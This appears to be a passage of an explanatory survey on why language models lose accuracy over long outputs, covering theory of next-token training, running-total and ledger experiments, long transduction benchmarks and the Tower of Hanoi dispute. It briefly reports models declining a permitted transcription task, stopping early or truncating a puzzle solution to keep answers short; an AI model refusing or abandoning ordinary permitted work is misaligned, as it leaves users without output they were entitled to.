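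*A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) covers the case where only the final answer matters. A generator adds M tokens to a prompt, and the last token is the answer. A learner that doesn't know the generator guesses the answers to a series of prompts, and after each guess it sees only the correct final token. If the set of possible generators is simple enough to learn in the one-token case, the number of wrong guesses grows at most with the logarithm of M, which only doubles as M rises from 100 to 10,000.

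### When no candidate matches human text

It is very unlikely that any network of practical size reproduces the distribution of human text exactly. Rohatgi and colleagues studied the case where the best available model only comes close. They found cases in which that model's squared distance from the true distribution is d, but next-token training picks a model whose squared distance is on the order of dT, up to a constant, where T is the sequence length. More data does not help in these cases, because the worse model scores better on the training objective.

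For example, suppose 1% of the training documents are of an odd kind. Model A is perfect on the other 99%, but its loss is 2 nats per token higher than necessary on the odd ones, which averages 0.02 nats over all documents. Model B's loss is 0.01 nats higher than necessary on every token of every document. Training on log loss selects B because its average loss is lower. Yet nearly all the documents A writes are perfect, and its only fault is that it fails to produce the odd kind. B's small errors add up over 10,000 tokens, so a judge who knew both B's distribution and the real one could tell nearly all of B's documents from real ones.

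Rohatgi and colleagues proved that a method which compares whole sequences avoids the growth with T, but it requires too much computation to run on realistic models. They also proved that no objective made of separate losses for each token can avoid the growth in every case. That proof gives limited reason for concern, because it uses models with separate rules for each step and a best candidate whose squared distance from the expert is only 2^(−T), which is negligible at 10,000 tokens even when multiplied by T. Their evidence against ordinary log loss is stronger, since it covers larger mismatches. For a simple family of models, they showed that no efficient algorithm can remove nearly all of the growth, assuming that a certain problem from cryptography is hard. Learning the text in blocks of K tokens can reduce the factor from T to T/K when there are only two possible tokens, but the computation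 required rises steeply with K.

Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026), in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*, argue that the growth comes from the choice of distance. They use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the model's average extra log loss over a whole sequence compared with a perfect model, and which next-token training minimises. By this measure, the trained model's mismatch is at most a constant multiple of the best candidate's, however long the text. The error from limited data does grow in proportion to T, and Xu and colleagues proved that this growth is unavoidable. In the example above, A has a divergence of 200 nats and B only 100, so B is the better model by this measure. The two papers agree that training selects B but differ on whether that is a mistake. For someone who wants usable documents, A may be the better choice.

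A constant factor is also of little use when the best candidate's own divergence grows with length. Xu and colleagues use a standard inequality to convert the divergence (KL) into a limit on lost quality, the square root of KL/2. This limit reaches 100% at 2 nats, which over 10,000 tokens is an extra loss of 0.0002 nats per token. For the Delphi model that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested, the gap between its loss and the estimated floor is roughly 6,000 nats over 10,000 tokens, so the inequality guarantees nothing about the quality of the model's texts, though they might still be useful.

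Some mismatch would remain even with a perfect network, because the prompt leaves things out. In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) defined a task's reliability ceiling as the share of the uncertainty about the output that the prompt removes, and proved that no model of any size can exceed it. Retrieving the relevant files can raise the ceiling when a request depends on a codebase the model hasn't seen, but no amount of context will remove uncertainty about the reader's taste. Majumdar also derived an upper limit on the accumulated generation error for tasks in which tokens depend mainly on their neighbours, and a lower limit for tasks with dependencies across the whole output. Majumdar puts code in the first group, which is doubtful for long programs, where line 900 may call a function from line 10.

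### Text that a limited judge cannot tell from real text

Cao and Vempala dropped the assumption that some candidate matches the expert exactly. They weakened the goal instead, requiring only that programs of limited size, called judges, cannot easily distinguish the model's continuations from real ones. A judge reads a genuine opening and the next k tokens, then outputs yes or no. Its advantage is the difference between how often it outputs yes for the model's continuations and for the real ones, averaged over positions in real documents. The model passes if no judge up to a given size has an advantage above ε.

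The proof shows that any successful judge can be used to improve the model. If a judge has an advantage of α, one can build a slightly larger model that makes the suspicious continuations less probable and has a log loss at least α²/4k lower per token. So if a model has the lowest loss possible at its size, and a slightly larger one improves on it by less than ε²/4k, no judge of the given size can have an advantage above ε. Such improvements can't continue indefinitely, because the loss starts at a finite value and can't fall below zero. Cao and Vempala therefore pick a starting size at random from a long enough range and train a model of that size and one slightly larger. This procedure succeeds with probability at least 90% and doesn't require knowing what the judges detect.

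The size of the model they need is on the order of

(k²/ε⁴) × (ℓ + k)

where ℓ is the size of the largest judge. The length of the whole document does not matter, but the length of the stretch does. Going from k = 100 to k = 10,000 multiplies the required size by 10,000 if the judges are much larger than k, and by up to a million if they are small. With ε at 10% and k at 10,000, the formula gives a trillion times (ℓ + 10,000), before a constant factor. The training procedure would also have to detect improvements of 0.00000025 nats per token.

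Computing time is a worse problem, because the bound on it grows exponentially with k. Cao and Vempala think this is unavoidable for some kinds of text. One example is documents that give a large number followed by its prime factors. A small judge can multiply the factors and check that they are prime, but a model given only the number has to factor it, and nobody knows how to do that quickly for large numbers on ordinary computers.

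Each test starts with an opening from real text, so the theorem with k = 100 covers the first 100 tokens the model writes after that opening. It does not cover a 10,000-token answer made of a hundred such stretches, because every stretch after the first would continue the model's own text. Covering the whole answer requires k = 10,000, with the requirements described above.

Passing such a test can amount to getting the answer right. If the training documents are all correct derivations and a small program can check a derivation, that program is one of the judges, so the model's derivations can be wrong at most a fraction ε of the time. If the training documents contain errors, a model that imitates them perfectly will reproduce the errors too. Plans are harder to check than derivations, because whether a plan for a business or an experiment will work often depends on facts outside the text,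 which no judge of the text can check. The advantage is also an average over ordinary documents, so a model could fail on every unusual planning problem and still pass if such problems made up less than ε of the total.

### Training and use of real models

These theorems describe the model with the lowest loss, which training may not find. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that teacher forcing can fail to teach certain planning tasks even to networks that can represent the solution. Cao and Vempala assume that training can minimise the loss over the true distribution of text, and leave open how many documents that would take. Their proof covers recurrent networks, which read text one token at a time and carry a memory forward, but not the transformers now in common use. People also change how a model samples, for instance by always taking its most probable token, so the text no longer follows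 the distribution the theorems apply to.

Reinforcement learning changes the problem more fundamentally, because it rewards good answers whether or not they resemble human text. It resembles DAgger, with a score in place of the expert's corrections. A model trained this way can make fewer mistakes while moving further from human text, so a bound on that distance no longer measures its reliability. *How reinforcement learning after next-token prediction facilitates learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2026) analyses models that first learn from a mixture of short and long written solutions to a single task, and identifies mechanisms by which reinforcement learning then improves on next-token prediction.

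## Experiments in carrying out a given plan step by step

Researchers have to test a trained model to find out how often it makes mistakes and whether the rate changes during a long run. Most long tasks mix several causes of failure, which makes errors hard to attribute. An agent that books the wrong flight may not have known the airline's baggage rules, may have had a bad plan for comparing flights, or may have misread one price in a long list. Sinha and colleagues call these failures of knowledge, planning and execution. They suspected that critics were attributing execution errors to poor reasoning, for instance in long Tower of Hanoi puzzles, where models follow the correct plan for many moves before they go wrong. Their running-total task supplies the knowledge and the plan, so that only execution can fail.

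### The running-total task

The list of words and numbers, which Sinha and colleagues call a dictionary, has 100 entries. The model is also given a few worked examples. In each turn, the experimenters send one or more of the words, and the model replies with only the new total. Every run has new numbers, so the model can't have memorised the answers.

Suppose the dictionary includes alarm = 88, coach = −31, doubt = −64, cable = −32, adult = 84 and fault = −19, and each turn has two words. The first turn is "alarm, coach", and the correct reply is 57. The second, "doubt, cable", takes 96 off the total, which leaves −39. The third, "adult, fault", adds 65, so the reply should be 26. To calculate 26, the model has to look up 84 and −19 and find −39 in its last reply, so it can ignore the first turn.

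In the main experiments each turn had one word, so each turn was one step. Sinha and colleagues ran 100 sequences on each of seven open models: four sizes of Qwen3, from 4 to 32 billion parameters, and three of Gemma3, from 4 to 27 billion. They told the models to answer without reasoning tokens.

All but the two smallest models got nearly every first step right. Yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns. According to the horizon formula, a constant error rate would have to be 4.5% per step to cause that drop, which is much higher than the error rate on the first step. In both families, larger models stayed accurate for more turns, and the gains showed no sign of shrinking with size, though four sizes are too few to establish a law.

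Sinha and colleagues tested models on looking up numbers and on adding two numbers. When the models did only one of these operations, accuracy stayed near perfect over long runs. When they were given the numbers and had to keep a running total, accuracy declined slowly. It declined much faster when they also had to look up the numbers. Accuracy therefore starts to fall when a model has to carry a value forward, and falls faster when the model has to do another operation at the same time.

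Step accuracy, which ignores whether the starting total was right, also fell as the runs went on. This may be partly because the sums get slightly harder, since the total is typically several hundred after 100 words. Sinha and colleagues considered two possible larger causes, the length of the context and the presence of the model's own mistakes in it.

### Separating long context from earlier mistakes

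An ordinary run can't separate these causes, because later turns have both more text and more errors before them. The experimenters therefore replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones in the same format, made a chosen share of them wrong, and scored the model's own reply at turn 100. This varied the share of errors while keeping the length of the history fixed. If accuracy drops as the share of errors rises, the errors are responsible. If accuracy is lower at turn 100 than at turn 1 even when the history has no errors, length is the more likely cause.

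The Qwen3 and Gemma3 models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start even when every earlier reply was correct, and their accuracy fell further as the share of wrong replies rose. Size helped when the history had no errors. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B-Instruct, which each have more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 in that case, but they still got worse when their history contained errors. Sinha and colleagues named this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning.

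They suggest that this happens because models learn to produce a likely continuation of whatever text they have. This is useful when the prompt contains worked examples, because the model picks up the pattern. But when the history is full of wrong totals, the model picks up that pattern too, and the likely continuation is another wrong total.

However, self-conditioning can't explain the short horizons, because it takes effect only after the first error in a run. Suppose a model gets 1% of steps wrong while its history is clean, and 5% once it has made a mistake. Over 100 steps, it has a 37% chance of making no errors, the same as if the rate had stayed at 1%, but it makes about 2.5 errors on average instead of one.

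*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) found a similar pattern in written reasoning on problems that require keeping track of a changing state. A step was wrong 8.9% of the time after a wrong step and 3.1% after a correct one. Some of that gap could come from hard problems that produce several errors each. The artificial histories rule out this explanation for the running total.

### Removing old history

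If a model's earlier mistakes cause new ones, removing them from its context should help. Sinha and colleagues tested this on Gemma3-12B by keeping only the most recent turns in its context, and the fewer turns they kept, the longer the model stayed accurate. The method suits this task unusually well because the latest total contains everything the model needs from earlier turns. It wouldn't work if the model later had to recall which word came third. Removing turns also shortens the context, so the improvement doesn't show how much of the decline in accuracy came from earlier errors and how much from context length. In runs without errors, any gain must come from the shorter context.

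Later work supports trimming the context but differs on why this helps. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) reports a synthetic experiment supporting its hypothesis that a model can become less reliable as its own output fills the context. It compresses the earlier reasoning so that the model always works from a short context. *LEAD* (2026) compared shortening the context with splitting the work into isolated steps, and found that isolating the steps improved reliability more than shortening the context did.

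Deleting an agent's record of a mistake may not undo the mistake. If the agent has put a wrong figure in a spreadsheet, the figure is still there after the agent's history is deleted. In the running-total task, a mistake exists only in the history. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) points out that experiments on self-conditioning used artificial histories with no outside environment, so they couldn't separate the effect of a bad record from the effect of an error that remains in the environment.

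Sinha and colleagues also told models to check their last total before each update. When the Gemma3 models wrote out their reasoning, this checking helped at first but used up their context sooner. Qwen3 models with reasoning enabled hardly improved and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking.

### Models that reason before they answer

Self-conditioning disappeared when the Qwen3 models could write reasoning tokens before each reply. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier reply in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning rewards these models for getting the answer right, which may weaken the habit of continuing a pattern. The test also removed the reasoning from previous turns, so the model may have treated each turn as a separate task.

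In their reasoning, the models didn't refer back to their earlier answers. This would explain why wrong answers did no harm, but it is odd, because a model that ignored the last total would have to add up all the words again from the beginning.

Gemma3 models that were asked to think step by step still did worse after histories containing errors, even when the experimenters wrote matching reasoning for every earlier turn. The Gemma3 models differed from the Qwen3 models both in their training and in having the old reasoning in their context, so comparing them doesn't show which of the two explanations is right.

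On another task, removing old reasoning badly hurt performance. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had the open model gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, an algorithm that turns a message into a fixed-length code, using 196 tool calls. In the basic version, the tools do the arithmetic, but the model has to carry four numbers of up to ten digits from call to call and rearrange them after each of 64 rounds. One wrong digit makes the final code wrong. Through one provider, 34 runs produced a code, and 21 of those codes were correct. If the error rate were constant, it would be about 0.25% per call. Another 71 runs produced no code, but some of these were development runs that Pai and Xian had stopped themselves.

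When the model's context didn't include its reasoning from previous turns, the success rate collapsed, although the model, prompt and input were the same. Moving the identical text into the model's visible messages didn't help, and those runs usually failed within the first 12 to 24 calls. The model may depend on its reasoning appearing in the same place as in training. It can keep a running total without its old reasoning because each visible reply states everything needed for the next step. MD5 requires more bookkeeping between calls, and Pai and Xian found that new errors most often began in the rearrangement of the four numbers.

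There is also evidence that reasoning doesn't always protect models from mistakes already in their context when problems are harder. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models one or two incorrect solutions to a problem and told them to check these before writing their own. On ten difficult problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, one incorrect solution cut the accuracy of gpt-oss-20b from 52% to 18%, and that of gpt-oss-120b from 66% to 44%. GPT-5 went from 89% to 88%, and Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 99%, though both of these models lost a few points on the 2025 competition. Telling models that the solution was wrong did not generally restore their accuracy.

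To see what models took from the failed attempts, Cheng and colleagues used a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. After seeing an incorrect solution, the models wrote new ones that were closer to it in structure than solutions written from scratch were. By contrast, a wrong running total contains no method that a model could copy for the next addition. The incorrect solutions came from a small set of models, not always from the model being tested, so this effect is broader than self-conditioning. The result still makes it unsafe to assume that a reasoning model can ignore every mistake in its context, particularly if the model is small.

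### How many steps fit in one answer

Sinha and colleagues also gave models many words at once and asked for a single total. They looked for the longest list that each model could total correctly at least 80% of the time. The table shows the results for leading models in 2025, and its last column gives the constant error rate per word that would produce each result.

| Model | Words at 80% accuracy | Equivalent error rate per word |
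|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 0.01% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 0.05% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 0.06% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 0.19% |
| Large models without written reasoning | 6 at most | 3.7% or more |

If GPT-5 wrote five tokens of reasoning for each word, its longest list would take about 10,900 tokens. This is direct evidence that a model could carry out a simple plan of roughly 10,000 tokens with an 80% success rate. At the same error rate per word, a 99% success rate would limit the list to 98 words.

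Numbers can be added in any order, so a transformer could in principle learn to add many of them in parallel, without writing anything down. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a chain of 2 × 2 matrix multiplications, which computer scientists believe is harder to do in parallel. The models couldn't reliably multiply even two matrices without written reasoning, but managed substantially more with it.

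A model's horizon in steps also depended partly on how the experimenters divided the words into turns, but the effect differed between models. With the total number of words fixed, Qwen3-32B did worse over many short turns, while Gemma3-12B did worst when the number of turns and words per turn were both moderately high.

These scores only cover models up to 2025. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) introduces StateBench, the closest comparison for newer models. In StateBench, a model reads a long list of changes to several variables and has to give their final values. In the easier problems, each change sets a variable to a stated value, such as x = 4, so only the last change to each variable matters. In harder ones, a change can depend on the current value, as in x = x + 5, so missing any line can spoil the answer. This is essentially a running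 total that starts again after reaching a maximum. The hardest problems also swap variables.

Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash all did well on the easier problems, but on the two harder kinds they fell to chance level between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens of input. Even a low error rate per line could explain this. With 1,000 changes that all matter, an error rate of 0.5% would leave less than a 1% chance of a correct answer. The test also measures how models handle long inputs, so its results can't be converted into a number of reliable output tokens. They do show that leading models still had trouble with accurate tracking over a long sequence in the autumn of 2026.

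The same study also trained much smaller networks, with 275 million parameters, on lists of 8 to 256 changes. The recurrent networks, which update a stored state as they read, solved running-total problems perfectly at up to 64,000 changes. Standard transformers of the same size didn't generalise reliably beyond their training lengths. The failures of large models on this task therefore depend on architecture and training, and don't prove that next-token predictors in general must fail.

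### Different errors in the same run

A running total gives one score per step, which can't show whether some abilities last longer than others. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) measured three abilities at once by giving Qwen3-8B, without reasoning tokens, a ledger of 400 records. For each record, the model had to write a count of the records so far, copy a short code, and add two numbers. If the code had appeared before, the model had to write "DOUBLON", French for duplicate, in place of the code and sum. Some codes reappeared after 5, 40, 150, or 300 records. The model's replies, including wrong ones, stayed in its context.

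The count was never wrong in 20 runs totalling 8,000 steps. Errors in the code or sum stayed between about 0.4% and 0.5% per step, though there is too little data to rule out a moderate increase. Errors in recognising duplicates rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second, counting only runs with no earlier error of that kind. Repeating the experiment on a second machine gave nearly the same figures. The context was about 5,900 tokens long at step 100, so the halfway point came at roughly 12,000 tokens, most of them probably input.

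The task's growing difficulty can explain the late errors, even if the model got no worse at the same job. A code can only come back after 300 records once the run is past step 300, so the hardest duplicates all came late. The model missed 20 of 80 duplicates at a distance of 150 records, but at the short distances it did no worse in the second half than in the first. It also reported new codes as duplicates once in the first half and 39 times in the second. With more codes in the context, there are more chances to confuse a new one with an old one.

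Serval checked whether self-conditioning could be responsible by looking only at steps with no earlier error of any kind. Errors on duplicates still rose, from 3 in 2,682 steps to 5 in 385. These counts are small, but they are consistent with the point that the first error in a run must have another cause.

Adding one to the last number is much easier than looking up a value and adding two digits, which may explain why the count was perfect while the Qwen3 models' running totals were poor. Serval warns against reading much into the perfect count, because the model could produce it by continuing an obvious pattern. The results suggest that "keeping track of a value" is too broad a description to predict how long a model will stay accurate.

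Counting errors were also easy to cause. In some runs, Serval inserted extra text before every record and measured how many of those runs had at least one counting error.

| Text before each record | Length of run | Runs with a counting error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 400 steps | 0 of 20 |
| The rules, repeated | 400 steps | 6 of 8 |
| A list of codes already seen | 400 steps | 20 of 20 |
| Irrelevant text | 400 steps | 20 of 20 |
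| Irrelevant text | 200 steps | 15 of 20 |
| Irrelevant text and neutral filler | 200 steps | 19 of 20 |
| Irrelevant text and the correct last count | 200 steps | 0 of 20 |

The list of codes, which was meant to help, reduced errors on duplicates but made the count wrong in every run. Neither the list nor the irrelevant text had much effect on errors in the code and sum, so a test of those alone would have missed the damage. A developer who adds reminders or search results to an agent's context could likewise reduce one kind of error while causing another, without noticing.

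In another experiment, Serval added 10 to one of the model's own counts, then let it continue. All 20 runs carried on from the wrong number. When each later message included the correct last count, all 20 returned to the right sequence within two steps. A single reminder was less reliable. Fifteen runs with the irrelevant text received one after their first counting error. Eight then counted correctly for at least five steps, but four of those eight later went wrong again.

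This confirms that a model's earlier output can make its later output wrong, but the effect differs from self-conditioning. A model that continues 110, 111, 112 when it should have written 100, 101, 102 still adds one correctly each time, so it makes no further errors by Sinha and colleagues' measure of step accuracy. Under self-conditioning, it would also become worse at adding one. Both are failures for someone who needs the right final count, but restoring the correct value fixes only the inherited error.

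Larger models handled duplicates better, as they had running totals. Compared with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, the rate of first errors on duplicates past step 173 was about 8 times lower for the 14-billion model and about 28 times lower for the 32-billion one. The count didn't improve steadily with size. It failed in 14 of 20 runs at 4 billion parameters, in none at 8 or 14 billion, and in 2 at 32 billion. All these models belonged to one family and ran in compressed form without reasoning tokens, so the error rates may not carry over to other models.

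### From synthetic tasks to real work

With a synthetic task, experimenters can change one thing, such as the number of errors in the history, and know that it caused any difference in the results. They can also grade every step exactly and produce as many new examples as they like. None of this is easy with a research project or a large program, where two experts may disagree about which step went wrong.

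The error rates don't transfer to other tasks, because they can change a great deal even when the task stays logically the same. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, asked 205 models to count identical items in a row. One frontier model could count up to 89 copies of the letter "a" when commas separated them, but only up to 19 when section signs did. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* likewise found that the open models it tested did much better on some layouts of a problem than on others with identical content.

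Dai and Fan's test also shows that the value of reasoning depends on the task. The median model lost count of identical items at 50, and the best at 627. In 77 models that could run with or without reasoning, turning it on increased the number of tokens by a median factor of 224 but didn't change the median point at which they lost count. Three models did much better on other long tasks in which they could write down a current value and find their place again. When items are identical, a model can't tell which one a written note refers to, as it can with the words in a running total. Real work contains both kinds of problem, though a person or an agent with access to code would write a short program for either of these tasks.

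Sinha and colleagues regard success on their task as necessary for long real-world work, but not sufficient. A real agent has to choose among many actions, some harder than others, and may have several good plans. It may also be able to undo its mistakes. Success on the task may not even be necessary if the agent can use a tool for the arithmetic.

One way to test such a link is to see whether models that do well on a simple task also last longer on realistic ones. Dai and Fan found that models' counting limits were correlated with their METR time horizons, even after controlling for general capability. They treat the idea that a model needs to count well to do long tasks only as a hypothesis.

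## Tests of single outputs thousands of tokens long

In most of the experiments with running totals and ledgers, the model wrote short replies and received a new message before each one. A model usually writes a converted data file or a story in a single output, so it has to keep track of its place on its own from beginning to end. Researchers can check the whole output if every part has a known answer, as in a list of sums or the moves of a puzzle. Stories have no such answers, so researchers count missing sections, contradictions and instructions the model didn't follow, and they often rely on another model to find them.

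### One operation, thousands of times

Willette, Puvvada and Ginsburg (2026), in *Staying on Task*, describe Long-Transduction, a benchmark from the chip company NVIDIA. The model reads a long list of records, does one simple operation on each, and writes out all the results. In the arithmetic task, the input record

[3]4+8-3+2

has to come out as

[3]4+8-3+2=11

Each record has an ID number in brackets. In the sorting task, each record is a short list of strings, such as c0a8e1d2 and a1b2c3d4, which the model must put in order. In the lookup task, the model is given a dictionary (a3f = quick, b91 = fox) and must write the words that match each pair of codes. In the table task, it must rearrange rows and columns or replace codes in the cells. A record counts only if it is exactly right.

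Each model gets 1,440 documents, five for each combination of four tasks, three input formats, four difficulty levels and six lengths. The lengths run from 4K to 128K tokens, counting input and output together. About half of each total is output, and a 128K document needs about 61,000 output tokens.

| Model | Records correct at 4K | Records correct at 128K | Perfect documents at 128K |
|---|---|---|---|
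| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.9% | 55.4% | 41 of 240 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 88.3% | 44.1% | 11 of 240 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.1% | 13.8% | 0 of 240 |
| Falcon-H1 34B | 71.9% | 3.6% | 0 of 240 |

The 16K and 32K documents require outputs of about 8,000 and 16,000 tokens, the closest to 10,000. DeepSeek's accuracy fell with every increase in document length, so at these two lengths it is between 91% and 55%. If it fell by the same amount with each doubling, it would be about 77% at 16K and 70% at 32K. The accuracy of Olmo 3.1 32B, which can't handle documents longer than 32K, fell from 41.9% at 4K to 8.3% at 32K.

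These averages combine tasks with very different accuracy. At 128K, DeepSeek got 96.1% of arithmetic records right but only 26.2% of table records, and Qwen3.5 122B got 95.2% and 17.0%. These models can therefore write 61,000 mostly correct tokens, but length reduces accuracy much more when each record takes more work or is harder to find in the input.

The share of correct records poorly predicts exact completion, the share of documents with no errors. By the compounding formula, 99.9% accuracy per record would make only 37% of 1,000-record documents perfect. DeepSeek got 55.4% of records right. If its errors had been independent, practically none of its documents would have been perfect, but 41 were, because the errors were clustered in the others. The number of perfect documents matters more to someone who needs the whole file, since even one wrong record means checking and repairing the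 output.

*Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports an even steeper decline on a simpler task, copying a list of numbers exactly. With 100 numbers, Llama 3.3 70B reproduced 99.7% of them on average, and 66.5% of its copies were perfect, close to the 72% expected if errors were independent. It reproduced 23% of the numbers when the list had 300, and 1.5% when it had 500. A constant error rate per number would have kept the average at 99.7%. The score counts how many of the expected numbers appear in the output, so leaving numbers out by stopping early lowers the score as much as miscopying them. No model perfectly copied a list of 300 or more numbers.

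### Why line numbers help

Removing the record IDs from Long-Transduction lowered average accuracy across the models at 128K by 16.2% on arithmetic, 64.3% on sorting and 66.4% on lookup, compared with ordered records with IDs. The scoring rule explains some of this drop. If a model omits record 2 of 1,000, the scorer can use IDs to match the remaining records and marks only one wrong. Without IDs, it compares the outputs line by line, so it also marks nearly every record after the gap wrong.

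The same rule applies to all three tasks, though, so models must also lose their place more often in sorting and lookup, possibly because an arithmetic output repeats the original sum, which helps the model find the matching line in the input. A lookup output contains only the words, not the codes they came from. Models did better on shuffled numbered records than on unnumbered records in the right order, even though shuffling forces them to search the whole input for each number.

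Willette and colleagues also found that wrong outputs in the sorting task were often still in the correct order, even after they had stopped matching the required records. This suggests that the model could still sort but was sorting the wrong records. Willette and colleagues therefore recommend giving records stable IDs and saving long outputs in numbered chunks.

The scores probably understate what models can do with reasoning turned on. The prompts told models not to think, and none used reasoning tokens, which could have helped them check their place or work through a hard record. The table also has no closed models from companies such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Willette and colleagues left them out because in pilot runs they often declined the task, stopped early or asked for clarification. Stopping early is also a failure for a user who wants the file, but it is a different failure from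 getting the records wrong. A 2025 dispute over a children's puzzle centred on the same distinction.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of n disks, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The player moves the top n − 1 disks to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, and then moves the other n − 1 on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so n disks take 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Ten disks take 1,023 moves, or about 10,000 tokens at ten tokens a move.

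In *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study from Apple, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave the Tower of Hanoi puzzle to reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. A simulator checked every move, and any legal route to the goal counted as a success. Claude almost always solved the puzzle with five disks. The models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks (127 or 255 moves) and fell to nearly zero with more. Giving them the algorithm in the prompt didn't help. Near the point of collapse, the models also began to write fewer reasoning tokens, even though most were well below their token limits. Shojaee and colleagues saw this as a fundamental limit on these models' reasoning.

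*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by Claude Opus, attributed the failures to the design of the test. In a replication posted on Twitter, a model wrote out part of a solution, then wrote that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long. A program that checks only the final list of moves can't distinguish this from an inability to solve the puzzle. Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints the 32,767-move solution for 15 disks. They produced one with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials.

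The programs show that the models could write a correct algorithm, but not that they could execute it move by move for thousands of tokens. The limit on output length can't explain the collapse, because by Lawsen's count 64,000 tokens are enough for a solution with 12 disks, and most models had failed before nine. Lawsen's explanation therefore depends on models stopping before they reach the limit.

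In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues answered that the models had usually made a wrong move long before the end. With ten disks, the first error typically came within the first 100 or so moves, after roughly 1,000 tokens. With eight, it came at about move 40. A decision to shorten the answer wouldn't cause an illegal move that early. Random sampling didn't cause the failures either. DeepSeek-R1 solved the eight-disk puzzle 18.2% of the time with sampling, but never when it always took its most probable token.

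In an example from *BeyondBench* (2025), a small model, Qwen3-4B, wrote 22 correct moves of a seven-disk Tower of Hanoi solution and then put disk 5 on top of the smaller disk 3, which is illegal. It continued with illegal moves for another 40 lines and declared the puzzle solved at move 63, although the shortest solution has 127 moves.

Later tests ruled out the length limit as an explanation for the collapse on the Tower of Hanoi. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (Su, Marques and colleagues, 2025) gave Claude and DeepSeek models 30,000 tokens for puzzles of up to eight disks. No answer ran out of tokens, but the collapse still occurred. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time from the current position. This kept every output short, but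 success still fell sharply at around eight disks.

Su and colleagues also let non-reasoning versions of the models make each move through a tool, which blocked illegal moves and reported the new position. These models failed on smaller puzzles than before, often because they got stuck in loops of moves. The tool always gave them the correct position, so they had trouble choosing the next move as well as keeping track of the disks. Each setting was run only once, so the exact puzzle sizes at which the models failed are unreliable.

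Lawsen was right that the Apple study had counted unsolvable cases as failures in another puzzle, in which pairs of people have to cross a river under certain rules. With a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable versions, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably got 100 pairs across with a boat for four, which takes up to 200 moves. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few routes work. The number of moves was therefore a bad measure of how hard this puzzle was.

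All these results are for models from 2025, so they are weak evidence of how a model from late 2026 would do with ten disks. Sampling each move several times and taking a vote lets even older models produce much longer solutions, as in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025).

### How accuracy falls along a puzzle

The Hanoi errors don't fit a constant error rate. If half the runs had gone wrong by move 40, the constant rate would be about 1.7% per move, and Claude would solve a five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, only 59% of the time. It solved that puzzle almost every time. It also got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but fewer than 50 with twelve, although at a constant rate the first error would have come at about the same move in both.

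Raju and Netrapalli (2026) proposed another curve in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 for the first c moves of a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi solution. They labelled the disks randomly so that the models couldn't recite a memorised answer, and the prompt gave a simple rule for finding each move. Accuracy still collapsed when c was large. The formula (1 − r)ⁿ, which is LeCun's formula with different symbols, fitted their data poorly.

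Their explanation starts from attention, the part of a transformer that determines how much each earlier token affects the next prediction. If attention is slightly off for every token, the small errors can add up over a long context. The model writes a wrong token when the total error crosses a threshold. Raju and Netrapalli treat the largest error in a run as a random arrow whose typical length grows in proportion to c. If the arrow can point in two independent directions, the chance that it stays below the threshold throughout is

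P(correct) = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

where r measures the noise. The general formula has a second adjustable number, for how many directions the error can take. The table compares the two-direction case with a constant error rate when both give a 50% chance of success at 1,000 moves.

| Moves | Constant error rate | Accumulating noise |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 84% | 99.998% |
| 500 | 71% | 94% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 50% |
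| 2,000 | 25% | 16% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.7% |

If errors follow the right-hand column, a short test is even more misleading than it would be under LeCun's formula. A model could complete 250 moves almost every time and still fail half of its 1,000-move runs.

The formula fitted nearly all the results from eight tasks and about 200,000 prompts. It failed for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, but worked once the prompt forced the model to follow one fixed procedure. The good fit doesn't establish the explanation behind the formula, because a version in which the noise grows more slowly with length fitted about as well. Raju and Netrapalli preferred their version mainly because it gave more plausible numbers of error directions.

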